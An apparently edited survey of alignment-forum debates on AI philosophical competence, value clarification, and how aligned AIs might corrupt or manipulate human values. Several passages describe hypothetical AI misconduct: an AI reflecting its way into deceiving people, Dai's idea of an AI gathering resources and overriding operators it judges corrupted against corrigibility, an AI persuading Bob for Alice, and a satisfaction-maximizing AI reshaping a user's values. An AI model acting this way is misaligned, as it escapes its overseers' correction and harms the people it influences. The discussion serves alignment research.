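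Dai asked what exactly they would be agreeing to, and whether it meant halting technology at some level. Shah said he wanted to leave that decision to people and their AI systems when the time came. They might stop technological development, or continue it but hold off on colonizing space.

Dai then asked why the same optimism wouldn't make work on motivation less urgent too. If people can coordinate well enough to pause before making irreversible decisions about their values, they could presumably also coordinate to delay AI until researchers had solved motivation.

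Shah offered two reasons for treating the cases differently. Stopping AI development means interfering with a process already running, whereas in 2018 there were no established norms about how to use very advanced AI, and he expected the public to be especially wary of new things. He also thought people more easily accept limits on their future selves, particularly if they are compensated. For example, you might happily put off a trip to Mars if you were about to get a hovercar, and a society might put off colonizing space if automation were about to give everyone a life of leisure. He said he had started from an intuition and then looked for reasons, and that it wouldn't surprise him if someone refuted them within half an hour.

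Dai replied that AI development had once been new too, and "don't develop AI" had once been a limit on people's future selves. He asked whether it would have been reasonable then to leave alignment for later, expecting humanity to coordinate. If not, Shah's reasons don't support leaving value clarification for later either. Dai also wanted an example of a realistic global agreement that would solve the problem. Shah's reasons do identify a real difference, since nobody yet depends on colonizing galaxies for income. But the difference shrinks as the decision gets closer and people acquire a stake in it, which is how AI became hard to stop.

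Researchers who agree with Dai that the problem is important have mostly not worked on it. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described four of them anonymously, mostly from private conversations. One expected the first developer of human-level AI to gain a big lead, use it to create uploads (human minds running on computers), and leave philosophy to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind. The fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to work on intent alignment. Each choice is reasonable for one person, but Dai worried that together they left the problem far from being handled.

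### When people are wrong about how to reflect

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people make progress by getting closer to what they would want on reflection. *Metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true, bears on whether that is the right goal. Moral *realists* think some values are correct whatever people think of them, and *anti-realists* deny this.

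Christiano described the problem in terms of people's preferences about how society's values evolve, which Dai thought implicitly assumed anti-realism. Most mathematicians wouldn't say they have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs evolve. They want true beliefs, and any preferences they have about method are guesses about how to get them. If values are like that, an AI can't just help people reflect in whatever way they like, because their way of reflecting may itself be mistaken. The stakes are also higher for a realist, who would see a future devoted to the wrong values as a disaster, whereas an anti-realist can at least say that whatever values the future serves still belong to someone.

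Christiano didn't see why anti-realism made anything easier. People's preferences about how their values should change can be very complicated and can depend on facts they don't know, so people can misstate those preferences. If anything, he thought realism was the easier case, since people could check their changing views against a fact about what is right. He asked for an example of a mistake that a realist could recognize and that had no counterpart for an anti-realist.

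Dai's example was a user who says they want to discover their true values by some method X and asks the AI to help. Suppose X is spending ten years in a community where everyone already agrees with them. Dai said that if anti-realism is true, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to do X. If realism is true, the AI could also use its own understanding of metaethics to predict whether X would lead to the right values, and warn the user or refuse to help if it wouldn't.

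Christiano answered that he had never meant "wants" so narrowly. He distinguished what is good in the realist's sense, what the user wants in some idealized sense, and what the user wants at the moment, and he thought an AI serving either of the first two would behave in much the same way. That seems right for the plan to spend ten years in the community. If the user would drop the plan once they noticed that it could only confirm what they already believe, an AI serving their idealized wants has the same reason to warn them as an AI serving the moral truth.

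The two targets differ for a person whose reflection leads somewhere terrible. Someone might think carefully for a century, overlook nothing, and still want to dominate other people. An AI that serves this person's idealized wants has made no error in helping them, but a realist could say that both have gone wrong. Christiano's reply works for people whose idealized wants are close to whatever is right, and how many people that describes is a question for metaethics. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a family of arguments that make this closeness look less likely by using the evolutionary origins of people's values to challenge them. If natural selection favored certain moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it would be a lucky coincidence if those intuitions also matched moral facts that have nothing to do with reproduction.

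By the end of the exchange, Dai had narrowed his claim. He agreed that realism might be easier in some respects, but said the problem definitely gets harder if someone also has to work out which metaethical view is correct. Christiano's formula doesn't remove that task, although it may let people hand it to an AI.

*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI?* defends handing this work over to the AI. In its example, a developer gives a superintelligent, intent-aligned AI the single command to maximize ethical goodness. If asked straight afterwards, the developer would agree that "ethical goodness" might include things they weren't yet aware of, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power corrupted them. An AI that follows the intention behind the command will therefore allow for the developer's ignorance and weakness. On this view, worrying that an aligned AI will settle on bad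 ethics amounts to worrying that the person giving the command has different ethics from one's own, or has lost their good sense by the time they give it.

This shows that an operator can ask for a good outcome without a theory of ethics, but not that the AI can work out what the request means. The essay's argument for the second claim is that even GPT-4 could describe a much better world, without cancer, poverty or depression, and that a superintelligence would hardly understand ethics less well. But while almost everyone agrees about cancer, people disagree about simulated minds, the size of future populations, and how to compare one person's suffering with another's happiness. A command to do whatever is good gives the AI no way to tell when it has answered those questions correctly.

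### What would happen to an amplified person

Intent alignment aims, roughly, for an AI with the motives of a well-meaning human. In 2018, Alex Zhu asked how many actual humans would be safe if someone amplified them a quadrillionfold. He guessed that fewer than 100 people alive would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe, and he wouldn't have been surprised if the true number was below ten, or zero. He held this view weakly. He concluded that solving alignment requires solving hard problems in metaphilosophy, so researchers can't treat the two separately.

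He worried about *epistemic pits*, sets of beliefs that take an enormous or even infinite time to reason one's way out of. For example, he thought that if someone greatly amplified a religious leader, the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever. He suspected that humanity had avoided permanent pits mainly because no single ideology had come to dominate the world.

One critic couldn't make sense of these numbers. The critic argued that an amplified person wouldn't have to solve philosophy personally, and could let the world go on arguing as it does now while preventing nuclear war. The critic thought that more than 1% of people would do this, which would leave the world safer than it is today. In 2018, 1% of the world's population was about 76 million people, or 760,000 times Zhu's upper figure. Zhu agreed that giving power to one of his hundred would probably be better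 than the status quo, about which he was also pessimistic, but he didn't trust most people to hold back. He answered the suggestion that a five-minute lecture on the danger of locking in one's values might help by saying that people had already tried five-minute lectures on the dangers of building superintelligence.

Another commenter asked how anyone would know they were in a pit, since from the inside it looks the same as a correct conclusion. Zhu said this was what good metaphilosophical principles would be for. He thought nearly all of humanity was in one such pit, the failure to reach Buddhist enlightenment, which he believed carries real knowledge. His example illustrates the difficulty, because a reader who doubts it will conclude that Zhu is in a pit, and neither of them has a test that the other would accept.

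Zhu and one critic also disagreed about who the catastrophe would harm. The critic expected amplified people to think more, learn more, and achieve their values on reflection, which might be awful for everyone else but not for them. Zhu thought they might fail by their own standards. He said a religious person cares about consistency and good arguments in everyday life, so their reflective values include having true beliefs. He took this to mean that they would be an atheist on full reflection, but he wouldn't trust them to get there. The critic had a looser idea of reflection, in which any conclusion the person reached would count. A looser standard makes clarification easier to achieve but less valuable, and leaving the standard vague helps the argument for postponement.

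Zhu's argument is strongest against a plan that hands control to a single mind. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so good that it can safely optimize the future without accepting correction. Carlsmith thinks the goal should instead be AI systems that follow instructions safely while people keep making the important decisions, including whether to build a sovereign later. In that world, nobody receives a quadrillionfold amplification in one step, and people who disagree can still point out each other's mistakes. But if they get more and more of their advice from AI systems, the quality of their reflection will increasingly depend on how good those systems are at philosophy.

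### Building AI that is good at philosophy

Shah doubted that technical work could help with this. If an AI would do what its operators want on reflection, he thought solving motivation was enough. If it wouldn't, he couldn't see where it would get its instructions or why anyone would use it.

Dai answered that an AI can share its operator's aims and still be bad at philosophy. He proposed building AI that helps people with philosophical questions at least as well as it helps them with technical ones. Researchers might adapt Christiano's iterated amplification to philosophical questions, train a system to imitate human philosophers, or apply inverse reinforcement learning to the way people reason about philosophy. A user could then ask the AI whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a persuasive argument was a good one. Without such work, he expected AI to speed up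 technology more than moral understanding. Dai also made a more ambitious proposal, in which researchers would first solve metaethics and build the solution into the AI. The AI could then work out its user's real values and preserve them even if the user became corrupted.

Christiano thought the first proposal was reasonable. He thought AI could be made relatively better at philosophy through work on *factored cognition*, which breaks a hard question into many small ones, and on debate between AI systems. Unlike the second proposal, the first doesn't require anyone to settle metaethics before building advanced AI.

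*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* calls a metaphilosophical AI "white-box" if its designers understand how it does philosophy and "black-box" if they do not. A black-box system is hard to test or debug, and using one requires trusting something nobody fully understands. Some designs also seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems. This rules out safe testing and leaves a dangerous period when the AI is powerful but has not yet solved those problems.

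Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives a recent version of the case for postponement. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, moral status and metaethics right, but he denies that people have to answer them now, or even know which procedure would answer them. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, as they always have. In his view, an AI can make philosophical mistakes without disaster, as people do all the time. The important exception is a mistake that leads permanently down the wrong path.

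His exception is manipulation. People will rely on advanced AI systems for alignment research itself, and those systems will be able to manipulate them. So the systems need a good grasp of what counts as manipulation from the start, including in cases that people can't follow.

Carlsmith also explains why AI systems can't avoid philosophy. People learn a concept from familiar cases and then have to extend it to unfamiliar ones, for example when deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. There may be no objectively correct extension, but people may still care a great deal that an AI extends the concept the way they would. He therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, whereas Dai would want correct philosophy, if there is such a thing.

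Carlsmith divides the challenge into capability and disposition. A superintelligence will know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, so the capability will probably arrive eventually, though perhaps too late for the earlier systems that people use for safety work. The harder part is getting the AI to reason as humans would when it could reason differently. This makes value clarification a problem of motivation again, rather than competence. In 2018, Shah and Dai both treated philosophical ability as something that a well-meaning AI might lack. Carlsmith worries more about an AI that has the ability and uses it to reach conclusions people wouldn't endorse. For example, an AI committed to honesty might reflect on that commitment, decide that honesty is overrated, and begin to deceive people.

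Training such a disposition is difficult because nobody can grade the results. Researchers can test an AI's forecasting by waiting to see which forecasts come true. In ethics, they can observe which views philosophers come to share but not whether those views are right. The ability may also come too late, or not at all. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* asked what happens if AI systems overtake people in most areas but lag behind, or go wrong, in philosophy. By then it may be too late to pause, unless the systems realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand what that implies.

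Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, and estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI didn't find them, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would probably get closer than humans do. One argument is that evolution selected people for reproduction, and they became able to do philosophy as a side effect of general intelligence, so developers who aim at clear thinking should do at least as well. A supporter of the debunking arguments would say that the same history gives people less reason to think they are good at philosophy.

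The post describes two plans. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers use the grades to improve them. The improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce, so that each generation can judge work slightly better than its own. But small errors could build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of steering the next one correctly, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The post suggests training several lines of AI and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Convergence is good evidence only if the lines make different mistakes, and systems that learned from the same human writing may well share some.

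In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, for example giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to the ones that did best. According to the post, however, the best rules for science may not be the best ones for ethics, where everything could depend on starting with the right intuitions. The plan also can't begin until superintelligent systems exist, so it has the same dangerous interval as the black-box designs.

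Dai has since become less hopeful that AI can be both philosophically competent and aligned with people. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that because nobody has settled metaethics, a competent thinker should be uncertain about the nature of values. Some possible answers imply that an AI shouldn't always serve people. If there is an objective morality, for instance, the AI should presumably follow it when it conflicts with serving people. A competent AI therefore can't be sure that serving people is right. Dai thinks it should follow the advice he would give a competent human under moral uncertainty, which is to gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until someone has solved moral philosophy.

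This is Shah's case for waiting, except that the AI does the waiting. Keeping options open is prudent when people do it, but an AI that accumulates resources in case its operators turn out to be wrong is close to what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. The same reasoning counts against corrigibility, because a corrigible AI that was good at philosophy would often have to accept correction from people it had good reason to think were mistaken.

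A commenter suggested dividing the work among different systems. One system could do philosophical research with no conception of itself as an agent whose own conduct is in question. Others could use the results to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools could follow instructions without doing any philosophy. The commenter wasn't sure this would remove the conflict, but it would at least keep the conflict out of the research system, which wouldn't have to act on its conclusions. If the research found that what people want is wrong, though, the planning systems would have to understand that finding well enough to explain it, and keep serving those people while the people decided what to do about it.

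## When a helpful AI changes the values it serves

An AI that explains a philosophical finding to people may change what they value just by explaining it. Often that is what they wanted. But Dai worried that an AI could also make people's values worse while sincerely trying to help, even if no other AI was trying to manipulate them. In 2018 he described four ways this could happen:

- An AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Their values would then give senseless or nearly random answers.
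- It could offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of today's addictions to video games and social media.
- While looking for ways to make the world better for people, it could search so widely that it finds options they misjudge.
- It could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because people asked for arguments or because it was trying to help.

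Promises are an example of the first. Most people's sense of what a promise involves comes from a world where each person has one body. If an AI let them copy themselves, they would have to decide whether a promise binds both copies, and they might decide badly. The third is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a person's judgment is the measure and can become less reliable when an AI optimizes for it.

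Dai acknowledged that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent addictive technologies anyway, but he expected AI to make it much worse by speeding up technology more than moral understanding.

### Judgment outside familiar situations

Dai based this on two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They often fail after a *distributional shift*, when their inputs stop resembling the ones they learned from. They are also vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make them fail, such as a photograph of a cat with tiny changes that make an image classifier label it a truck.

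Dai saw no reason why human values wouldn't have similar problems. Before making this comparison, he had thought people had something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. Afterwards, he thought people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and behave badly outside it. That is why he compared the human to a badly designed AI. An AI can work around a few bugs, but if Dai is right, almost any large change to people's lives could take them outside that region.

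One commenter trusted instinct to keep people safe. Someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age will still feel that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that gut instincts also come from a narrow range of cases. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. He asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down, and whether the answer changes if you save it first but never plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Instinct offers little guidance on the last question, and leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

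Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures very similar to their training images. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone reasons their way to the conclusion they wanted. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where other humans had overcome this check, and doubted it would withstand a much more powerful attempt.

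Shah also mentioned that an adversarial example for one image classifier tends to fool classifiers with different designs, so combining several mostly doesn't help. This supports Dai's side, since a person's intuition and reasoning are at least as closely related as two classifiers. On balance, Shah agreed that some persuasive but wrong arguments probably work like adversarial examples.

Another commenter asked how someone's values could be mistaken. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people about what is in a picture, but there is no comparable standard for a person's values. The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, rather than to rank them at random. Dai had no definitive answer, but suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world instead of to the world directly. If a situation is too alien for people to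 model, they can't judge it. It is more dangerous when they easily form a model that is wrong. Dai thought that many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples of this kind, because they appeal to the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping.

A third commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values lead to bad choices, nobody can solve the problem. If they can, their full values were sound all along, and an AI that accurately modeled those values would be safe too. But people may identify these situations too late. A person may take ten years to recognize an addiction, and someone with a great deal of power may give an irreversible order before recognizing that the power has changed them. An accurate model of H prevents such harm only if the AI acts on what H would eventually recognize, even when H currently says the opposite.

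### The cost of asking

When an AI is unsure what fruit H likes, asking only interrupts H briefly. But when it is unsure whether H would accept some moral argument, it may have to present the argument to find out, and hearing it might change H's values. Assistance games leave out this effect because they assume H's reward function is fixed.

Even a small risk per question can add up. Suppose each question about H's deeper values has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shifting those values in a way H wouldn't endorse, and the risks are independent. After 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one such shift is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An AI that stops asking has to guess at those values. Dai thought a very cautious AI might be too indecisive to act or keep choosing poor options because they seem safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt him despite trying hard not to.

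Shah thought an AI could learn some of what to avoid from history. It could easily work out that power corrupts, that people have disliked the results, and that many people don't like others taking advantage of their motivations. If it also knew how a new technology would change people, it could probably tell whether they would welcome the change. But he thought predicting the change was hard, and he didn't know what to do about future changes unlike any in the past. Dai pointed out that a system trained on past cases to predict which technologies corrupt people would face distributional shifts of its own. So the AI's predictions may be least reliable in the same situations where human judgment is least reliable.

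### Christiano's version of the case

Dai put the risk that well-motivated AI corrupts human values at over 20% if superhuman AI arrived within roughly two decades, about as high as the risk from badly motivated AI. Christiano agreed that the problem was real but thought it less pressing, and he asked for the positive argument. He then sketched one himself:

1. The values people pursue may be very sensitive to changes in their environment.
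2. If so, values could change quickly. The change within one generation might be enough to halve the value of the future.
3. AI may speed up this kind of change far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent it. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of this.
4. A better understanding could have a large effect on how well people prevent it.
5. People's current understanding may be poor, and researchers have a realistic chance of improving it.
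6. So it matters a lot how well people understand the problem when they build advanced AI. Several generations' worth of change might happen before anyone, with or without AI, does enough new research to replace what they knew at the start.

The first premise needs some defense, because values have always varied with people's circumstances, and few people regret that their values differ from their ancestors'. Christiano offered three possible defenses. Perhaps past variation was bad too, and people should mostly care about their own values. Perhaps values are robust to the kinds of change that occur in nature but not to new kinds. Or perhaps people should accept ordinary variation, since they benefited from it, but not new kinds. The second defense is close to Dai's comparison with machine learning.

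If change continued at this rate for three generations, 0.5³, or an eighth, of the original value would remain. But as Christiano noted, the argument needs several uncertain premises to all be true. If four of them were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 6%. Only one of those probabilities is Christiano's, and he expected other arguments of this form to be worth exploring too.

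He also doubted that the main problem is a lack of understanding. He thought that if intent alignment is solved, people who care about the problem already have a reasonable idea of what to do, which is to keep their reflection separate from the pressures of competition. Most other people don't care about preventing unwanted changes to their values, or aren't inclined to think about how their preferences evolve. Someone could try to change that, but would be competing with many other influences.

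Dai drew the opposite conclusion from people's indifference. If users don't much care how their values change, AI designers have more influence over those changes, so research on how to use that influence well is more valuable. He also thought persuading a few designers to protect users' values would be easier than persuading all users to demand protection. People who care only a little might still accept protection if it required little sacrifice.

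Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to try to influence changes that other people neglect, but warned that some of these efforts are zero-sum. Two designers who both want users' values to "evolve in a positive way" may have opposite directions in mind. To users, a designer who guides indifferent people toward better values can also look much like one who manipulates them. Research on what distinguishes guidance from manipulation would be useful to both Christiano and Dai.

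### Sheltering reflection from competition

Christiano (2021) developed the idea of keeping reflection separate from competition in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses *deliberation* to mean thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements. *Competition* includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people toward whatever values and ideologies help them win.

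Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who would both like time to work out what they really want. They could agree to stop competing until they have done so, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage. Christiano instead proposes, as he had in his earlier exchange with Dai, that Alice and Bob reflect while aligned AI systems compete for them. Eventually Alice and Bob would contribute so little to the competition themselves that they would lose nothing by ignoring it.

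Christiano cares about intent alignment partly because, if people can't align the most competitive AI systems, the future may reflect whatever values are easiest to give those systems.

His plan also addresses some of Dai's concerns directly, because he wants people to stay isolated from things they can't comprehend and to make some changes slowly. For example, they shouldn't make themselves much smarter just because they can. In the discussion, he estimated that delaying space colonization loses about a billionth of its value per year. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose a millionth, far less than choosing the wrong values would. But he had imagined people deliberating for only ten years or perhaps a generation, and he conceded that even this might be unrealistic. He guessed that people would first need to reach quick agreements so that slow thinkers wouldn't fall far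 behind.

Christiano also found it scary to give up competition, because competition can expose bad thinking. If Bob's community reasons badly about facts, groups with more accurate views will normally outcompete it. Under the plan, Bob's AI secures his share of the future however badly he reasons, and he can use it for something absurd.

Dai suspected that people need the discipline of competition more than Christiano thought. He suggested that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of it. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves. People also argue partly to gain status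 and allies. If AI systems start competing on people's behalf, it isn't clear what will motivate people to argue well, or at all.

Christiano saw little evidence that societies would widely and permanently backslide in this way. He thought many scenarios where they do depended on threats of violence and insecure property, and he was imagining a world with secure property and comfortable lives. Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence of permanence, but that he was already watching severe backsliding on both sides of American politics. One person he had trusted with a great deal of his money now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a Covid vaccine. Such anecdotes show that intelligent people can quickly come to believe strange things, but not whether they would recover over a century of comfortable reflection.

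Dai expected failures of deliberation to destroy easily more than 50% of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that easy failures, meaning those the wisest people alive today could avoid, would destroy 10%, and hard ones another 10%. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the easy failures, so on his figures, removing competition entirely would lose about 5% of the potential value. He mainly worried that AI would let people lock in a mistaken view before they could abandon it, and he favored restricting some binding commitments. Such restrictions would help even if Dai is right about how often people go wrong, but much less if people never correct their mistakes on their own.

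The shelter also doesn't protect Alice from her own AI. Her rivals can no longer pressure her, but her AI still answers her questions, chooses what to tell her and maintains the place where she reflects. If she asks it for moral arguments, it may give her one that is persuasive but bad. So sheltered reflection works only if her AI can already help her think without corrupting her values, or if she can do the philosophy without its help.

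### When corruption is a failure of motivation

Suppose H likes reading in the evening and asks an AI to make those evenings more enjoyable. The AI gradually replaces the books with short video clips, and after a few months H wants nothing else. This would have appalled H at the start. Whether the AI's motivation or its competence failed depends on how the change came about.

If the AI foresaw that H would become someone H wouldn't want to be and went ahead anyway, its motivation failed, because it wasn't trying to do what H wants in Christiano's idealized sense. If the AI didn't know that clips could have this effect, it was aligned but made a mistake, like the assistant who uses a weedkiller without knowing it will reach the neighbor's well.

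The AI's training may also have rewarded it for changing H's values. Perhaps its developers scored it on how satisfied H was each month, and people who love clips give higher scores than people who love books. If the AI learned to seek high scores, its motivation is bad. If it learned to seek what H wants and believes that the scores measure this, Christiano could call it aligned but mistaken. Both versions would behave the same way. Under DeepMind's plan, both would count as misalignment, at least if the change harms H, because the plan treats flawed training as an intrinsic reason for an AI's behavior.

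Such changes are particularly hard to correct. In the factory and river example, the well-motivated AI recovered from its mistake because people complained. Here, H complains less as the change progresses and is delighted by the end. Shah and Christiano both rely on the operator to notice mistakes, so their plans are weakest when a mistake alters the operator's judgment. An AI that wants to help would have to treat H's growing satisfaction as only weak evidence that it is doing well, and would need another standard.

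### Which version of the person sets the standard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem formally. Researchers usually model an AI's decisions with a *Markov decision process*, in which the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The paper instead uses a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence the change.

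In the formalism, Θ is the set of reward functions that the person might have, and θ is one of them. When the person has θ, they give the reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) to the move from state s_t to state s_{t+1} through the AI's action a_t. A person with another reward function, θ′, can give the same move a different score. So before an AI can maximize reward, someone has to decide which θ to use to score each move.

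The example of H's evenings shows why this is difficult. Suppose H values a month of books at 6 and a month of clips at 2 when H is a reader, but values books at 1 and clips at 10 when H is a viewer. H starts as a reader, and one month of clips permanently turns H into a viewer. The AI is choosing between giving H four months of books and four months of clips.

| Who scores the plan | Books | Clips | What the AI chooses |
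|---|---|---|---|
| H as H is in each month | 6 × 4 = 24 | 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 | Clips |
| H as H is at the end | 6 × 4 = 24 | 10 × 4 = 40 | Clips |
| H as H is at the start | 6 × 4 = 24 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Books |

An AI that maximizes H's monthly satisfaction will use the first standard and turn H into a viewer, because that earns 8 more points. Nobody asked it to change H, and it can discover that the plan works without any concept of H's values. The paper argues more generally that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when people's reward functions can change.

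An AI that scores options by H's original values won't get H hooked on clips, but it will also never suggest that H learn the piano. Suppose H can either watch television, worth 6 a month, or learn the piano, worth only 2 in the first month but 10 a month once H has come to love it. These scores are the same as in the clips example, so the AI can't use them to distinguish getting hooked on clips from coming to love music.

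An AI that planned only one month ahead would have no incentive to change H, since in the first month books are worth 6 and clips only 2. It would never suggest the piano either. But if the first month of clips were worth 7 to a reader, it would choose clips and turn H into a viewer without aiming to.

One could also forbid any change unless both versions of H prefer it. This rule blocks the clips, because the reader objects, but it also blocks the piano, because the H who hasn't learned to love it objects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural notions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. According to the paper, these trade-offs seem inherent in choosing any objective.

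Christiano could reply that "what H wants" refers to an idealized H, who has thought about how they would like to change, rather than to any of these versions. The idealized H might welcome the piano and reject the clips. This seems to be the right distinction, but an AI would have to infer the idealized H's views from the real H while influencing the real H every day. The result would also depend on when the idealization started, because an H who already watched clips might still endorse watching them after careful reflection.

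### A standard that the AI hasn't influenced

One possible solution is to ask what people would have valued without the AI. A commenter on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* thought this would become increasingly hard to work out, because AI systems that are part of society will inevitably influence people's values in many ways. Researchers could at first compare people who use AI with people who don't, but after a few decades they might not find anyone whose values AI hadn't affected, at least indirectly. The commenter added that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. For example, if someone stops eating meat after a long conversation with an AI, people who disagree about the ethics of eating animals will disagree about whether the AI corrupted that person's values.

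Dai proposed building the standard instead of reconstructing it. He imagined human uploads living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, where they wouldn't face situations they weren't ready for and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate them. An AI's ultimate goal could be to do what these idealized humans would agree on after full reflection. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by learning from actual people instead. If those people became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out what the idealized humans would want and stop relying on the actual ones.

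Shah at first said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from far away. Christiano answered that idealized people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah accepted this but noted that they might decline some experiences that matter. For example, they would probably choose not to be waterboarded, even if they had to decide how much preventing it matters to people outside. Christiano added that idealized people might conclude that they were in a simulation, which could change how they behave.

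Dai's design also conflicts with corrigibility. It allows an AI to decide that its operators' values have become corrupted and to stop taking their word for what is good. This may save those values if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, it could treat the operators' objections as further evidence of corruption, leaving them no way to correct it. Christiano suggested that an AI could be corrigible to idealized humans instead of real ones. But until the AI can simulate those idealized humans, it has only its own guess about what they would say and the testimony of the people whose values are in doubt.

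## Defending people's values against other AIs

Other people's AI systems, as well as an operator's own, can change what the operator values, and some people will want to use theirs to change minds on purpose. In 2018, Shah suggested that if aligned AI systems mostly ran the world, unaligned ones wouldn't have much opportunity to manipulate people. Dai replied that manipulation can also come from an AI that is aligned with someone else. If Alice thinks she can gain by manipulating Bob, her AI's alignment with her won't stop her from using it to do so.

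### Two aligned AIs and one victim

Suppose Alice and Bob have inherited a wood together. Bob wants to keep it wild and Alice wants to build on it, so she asks her AI to persuade him. Over a year it drafts her letters, picks articles for her to send, and works out which of his doubts to press and when, all without threats or outright lies. By the end, Bob thinks his love of the wood was childish, and he signs the papers. Bob also has an AI, which reads his mail and sincerely tries to look after him, but it sees only affectionate letters from a relative.

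Alice's AI and Bob's AI were each trying to do what their own user wanted, so both are aligned by Christiano's definition. But if Bob would have rejected his new view had he been thinking more clearly, his values have still been corrupted, and better motives in either AI wouldn't have helped him.

Christiano's idealized sense of "wants" protects Bob only if Alice would be ashamed of the scheme on reflection, in which case her AI has misjudged what she wants. If she would do it again after careful thought, her AI has made no mistake. Under Hubinger's definitions, Alice's AI isn't impact aligned either way, because most of us would judge the manipulation to be bad. It also isn't intent aligned in his sense, because an agent that served Alice flawlessly would manipulate Bob even better.

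Bob could be protected by a more capable AI of his own, by rules against what Alice did, or by limits that a developer builds into her AI. Such limits depart from Christiano's definition, because an AI that refuses to manipulate Bob is, in that case, not trying to do what its operator wants. Commercial chatbots already refuse some requests, and people use them anyway. But the limits only help if Alice can't find another AI that lacks them.

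Shah preferred to intervene on people. He thought the same problems would arise with any technology that made a person smarter, and that addressing them in people would be easier than building an AI that corrects for them against its operator's wishes. This argument is reasonable for Alice's AI but weaker for Bob's, because Bob wants the protection and his AI lacks only the ability to provide it.

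### Whether defence comes free with competitive AI

Shah had treated value protection as an exception from the start. He was less optimistic about it than about value clarification, because an AI probably has to be very competent to defend people against manipulation and can't take its time becoming competent. A well-meaning AI that is bad at philosophy can put off the hard questions while it improves, but one that is bad at spotting manipulation can't wait until it gets better, because the manipulator decides when to start.

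Shah nevertheless called the problem less urgent because it seemed further away. Dai asked why it was further away, and added that people should work on it now in any case, if only to produce evidence of how hard it is, since that evidence might persuade humanity to delay advanced AI. Shah then withdrew his reason, saying he had jotted down an intuition and it had come out wrong.

Shah offered another reason in its place. Researchers already have to make aligned AI competitive, or economic pressure will push people toward unaligned AI. If they succeed, Bob's AI will be about as capable as any AI used against him, so he might be protected automatically. Shah granted that this wouldn't help much if defence is much harder than attack. He was also unsure whether a single unaligned AI could manipulate everyone while aligned superintelligent systems were around to stop it, and said he was confused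 about the whole topic.

Christiano (2019) stated a more general version of this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a game theory argument that in some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and they can't both win.

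Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. If the unaligned AI finds an investment that doubles its wealth, people's AI systems can invest in the same way, and the shares stay the same. But if it instead persuades 1% of the remaining human owners each year to give it control of their resources, then after 50 years people hold only 0.99 × 0.99^50, or about 60%.

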